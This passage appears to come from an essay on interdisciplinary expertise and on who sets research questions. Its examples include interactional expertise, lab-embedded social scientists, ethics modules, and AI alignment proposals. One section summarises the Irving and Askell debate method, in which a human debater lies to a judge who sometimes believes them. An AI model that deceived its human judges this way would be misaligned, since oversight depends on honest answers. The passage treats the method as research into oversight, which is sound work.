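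Collins's fluency was useful in arguments too. In 2000, Barry Barish, who directed the American detector project LIGO, told him that a smaller prototype had already achieved the low noise that the full-sized detector would need. Collins asked whether the larger machine would run in a different configuration, and whether that might create new noise. Barish agreed that it could, though he regarded such noise as a technical chore. A lawyer with this kind of expertise might ask the benefits agency's engineers whether their tests are still valid after the vendor updates its model.

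In another imitation game, blind people were far better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind, by 86 percent to 13 percent. Collins and his colleagues explain that blind people have listened to sighted people all their lives, while sighted people rarely hear blind people discuss their experience. Mixed teams could have the same imbalance. One lawyer among fifty engineers hears engineering talk all day and will probably learn to describe problems as engineers do long before the engineers learn to think about contracts.

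People can also easily overestimate what a short course can achieve. Collins and Evans point out that a clear explanation of a science can make people feel they understand it when they don't. Even people who become fluent in another field don't have to change their minds, and Collins remained a sociologist after he could pass as a physicist. *On interactional expertise*, a critique of his earlier work, objects that he treats the knowledge of activists, journalists, sociologists and some science administrators as equivalent, which could make the concept of interactional expertise less useful.

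### Social scientists in the laboratory

Erik Fisher, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, has tried to bring the two sides together while research is under way. In his Socio-Technical Integration Research programme, a social scientist or humanist joins a laboratory, typically for about twelve weeks, and regularly discusses with its members what prompted a decision they are making, which considerations matter, what else they could do and what might follow. From 2009 the programme placed doctoral students in about twenty laboratories in North America, Europe and Asia.

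Fisher first tried this in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado, where researchers reported practical changes, including changes to their safety practices. Such changes go beyond attitudes, but most improve a project without leading researchers to question its purpose.

In a study of two laboratories published in 2011, Daan Schuurbiers distinguished learning to pursue existing goals better from reflecting on the values behind them, and found that the conversations encouraged both. Someone who reflects on a project's purpose has at least begun to define the problem differently. However, reflection doesn't necessarily change the purpose, and a grant or an employer may already have fixed what the laboratory has to produce.

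The evidence has the usual weaknesses of small field studies. Laboratories that agree to host a social scientist are probably more open to criticism than others, and the social scientist who asks the questions often also judges whether they had an effect. Without a comparison to similar laboratories that had no social scientist, it is hard to say which changes would have happened anyway.

### Ethics inside computing courses

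Embedded EthiCS reaches far more people at an earlier stage. Harvard computer scientists and philosophers started it in 2017 to teach ethics inside ordinary computing courses. A philosopher and the course's teacher choose a topic that fits the technical material, and students usually spend a class and an assignment on it. In a course on interactive systems, they might discuss whether designers have a duty to make products that disabled people can use. This partly answers Cech's complaint that standalone ethics courses teach engineers to see ethics as separate from real engineering.

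In early surveys at Harvard, most students said they found the modules interesting. Matthew Kopec and colleagues (2023) evaluated a similar programme at Northeastern University and reported a positive effect on students' moral attitudes. Students also left the modules believing they were better prepared for the ethical side of their careers.

These results concern attitudes and confidence. A student who feels well prepared might still respond to the benefits agency's rising refusals by proposing a better test, without asking who wrote the contract. To find out whether the modules change how students define problems, researchers would have to give students a case, preferably months later, that doesn't mention ethics and ask them what is wrong.

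The modules may also do little to teach the power framing. Philosophers can teach students to ask what a designer owes to users without discussing who owns the company. And after the ethics class, students return to assignments graded on the same criteria as before.

### Who sets the question?

A team can include several disciplines and still work on a problem that only one of them chose. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019), both then at OpenAI, called for machine-learning researchers to collaborate with social scientists. They were working on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the more truthful one. They wanted social scientists involved because debate is useful only if people are good judges, and machine-learning researchers are not experts on people.

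AI systems could not yet debate well, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as the debaters. In one prototype, two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one lied about it to a judge who could not see it. At the end, each debater could show the judge one pixel. The honest debater usually won. But in an informal debate between computer scientists, a layperson misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. This is a good argument for involving people who know how to run experiments on communication.

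Irving and Askell wanted psychologists, economists, political scientists and others to help with such experiments, and announced that OpenAI was hiring social scientists full time. They admitted that they could not specify all the experiments they needed, and hoped that people from other fields would suggest some. But the purpose was to make an alignment method work. They discussed alignment with one person's values because even that was hard enough, which postponed the question of whose values should count. They also thought that an AI system could usually fall back on doing nothing when people disagreed, but that would not be safe for a claimant waiting for rent money.

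Askell has a doctorate in philosophy, so having authors from different fields did not by itself make this a political question. AI research more generally often uses people as a source of data. Bo and colleagues note that developers who train models on human ratings treat the human as a training signal and not as the subject of the research.

Nicholas Vincent, the lawyer Matthew Prewitt and others reverse the roles in their 2025 proposal for collective bargaining in the information economy. They start from the weak bargaining position of journalists, researchers and artists whose work AI companies use. Machine-learning researchers would help by estimating how much a group's data is worth to a model, so the group knows what to ask for.

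Lawyers who help define a problem do not always frame it as one of power. In a 2026 paper on "legal alignment", Noam Kolt, Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors from law, computer science and philosophy propose that AI systems should follow legal rules and borrow methods of legal interpretation, and that legal concepts should serve as models for reliable and trustworthy design. They bring a new source of standards into alignment research, but the main aim is still to design AI that behaves well.

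| Project | Starting question | What the other field would do |
|---|---|---|
| **Irving and Askell** | Can people judge debates between AI systems? | Social scientists would run experiments on judges. |
| **Vincent and colleagues** | How can people who produce information bargain with AI companies? | Machine-learning researchers would estimate what the data is worth. |
| **Kolt and colleagues** | How can law guide what AI systems do? | Engineers would build and test systems that follow it. |

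Vincent's and Kolt's papers are proposals, so they cannot yet show that letting lawyers help define the problem leads to better results. In both papers, and in Irving and Askell's, whoever chose the question also decided how the other field could help.

### The case for keeping the fields apart

Galison thinks science is strong because its parts are not unified. In the early 1900s, Albert Einstein, Hendrik Lorentz and others had rival theories of the electron and disagreed about what mass was. They still accepted that experiments on fast electrons could test their theories, and Lorentz was ready to give up his own when the first results went against it. Engineers and lawyers could similarly keep their own theories of disempowerment and agree on what evidence would count against those theories.

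Separate training may also help a pair of reviewers find more errors. Suppose an engineer and a lawyer each inspect the benefits agency, and each has a probability p of missing any given fault. If r is the correlation between their misses, then:

chance that both miss it = p² + r × p(1 − p)

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30 percent of faults and their misses are unrelated, so the correlation between them, r, is 0. Then 9 percent of faults get past both. Now suppose joint training cuts each reviewer's miss rate to 20 percent but also teaches them to look in the same places, raising r to 0.5. Then 12 percent of faults get past both, so the pair does worse even though each reviewer has improved. These numbers are invented, and joint training would have helped if r had risen less.

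Bo and colleagues describe an error that a different research method exposed. Researchers in explainable AI built tools to show users why a system had reached its answer, assuming this would help people work with it. Later experiments with users found that explanations could lead people to rely too much on the system and make worse decisions. More technical work on the explanations would probably not have revealed this.

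Joint work can also be superficial. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour more work on shared problems, warn that a forced synthesis could dilute separate lines of research. They describe collaborations in which one group handles fairness and the other handles alignment, but nobody studies how the two interact. People can also cite another field's concerns as cover without changing what they do. Bo and colleagues worry similarly about token research on human subjects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that only about 2 percent of papers include both fields' concerns while avoiding the disagreements between them, but their count doesn't show how many of those papers use the other field as cover.

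However, keeping the fields apart works only if somebody reads both, and AI safety and AI ethics papers seldom discuss each other's ideas. An agency that consults only engineers gets no benefit from a lawyer's list of faults. It could commission separate reports from an engineer and a lawyer and ask each for several causes, since managers noticed a broader range of problems when researchers encouraged them to name more. Neither specialist should see the other's report until both have finished, and the minister should have to respond to both in public.
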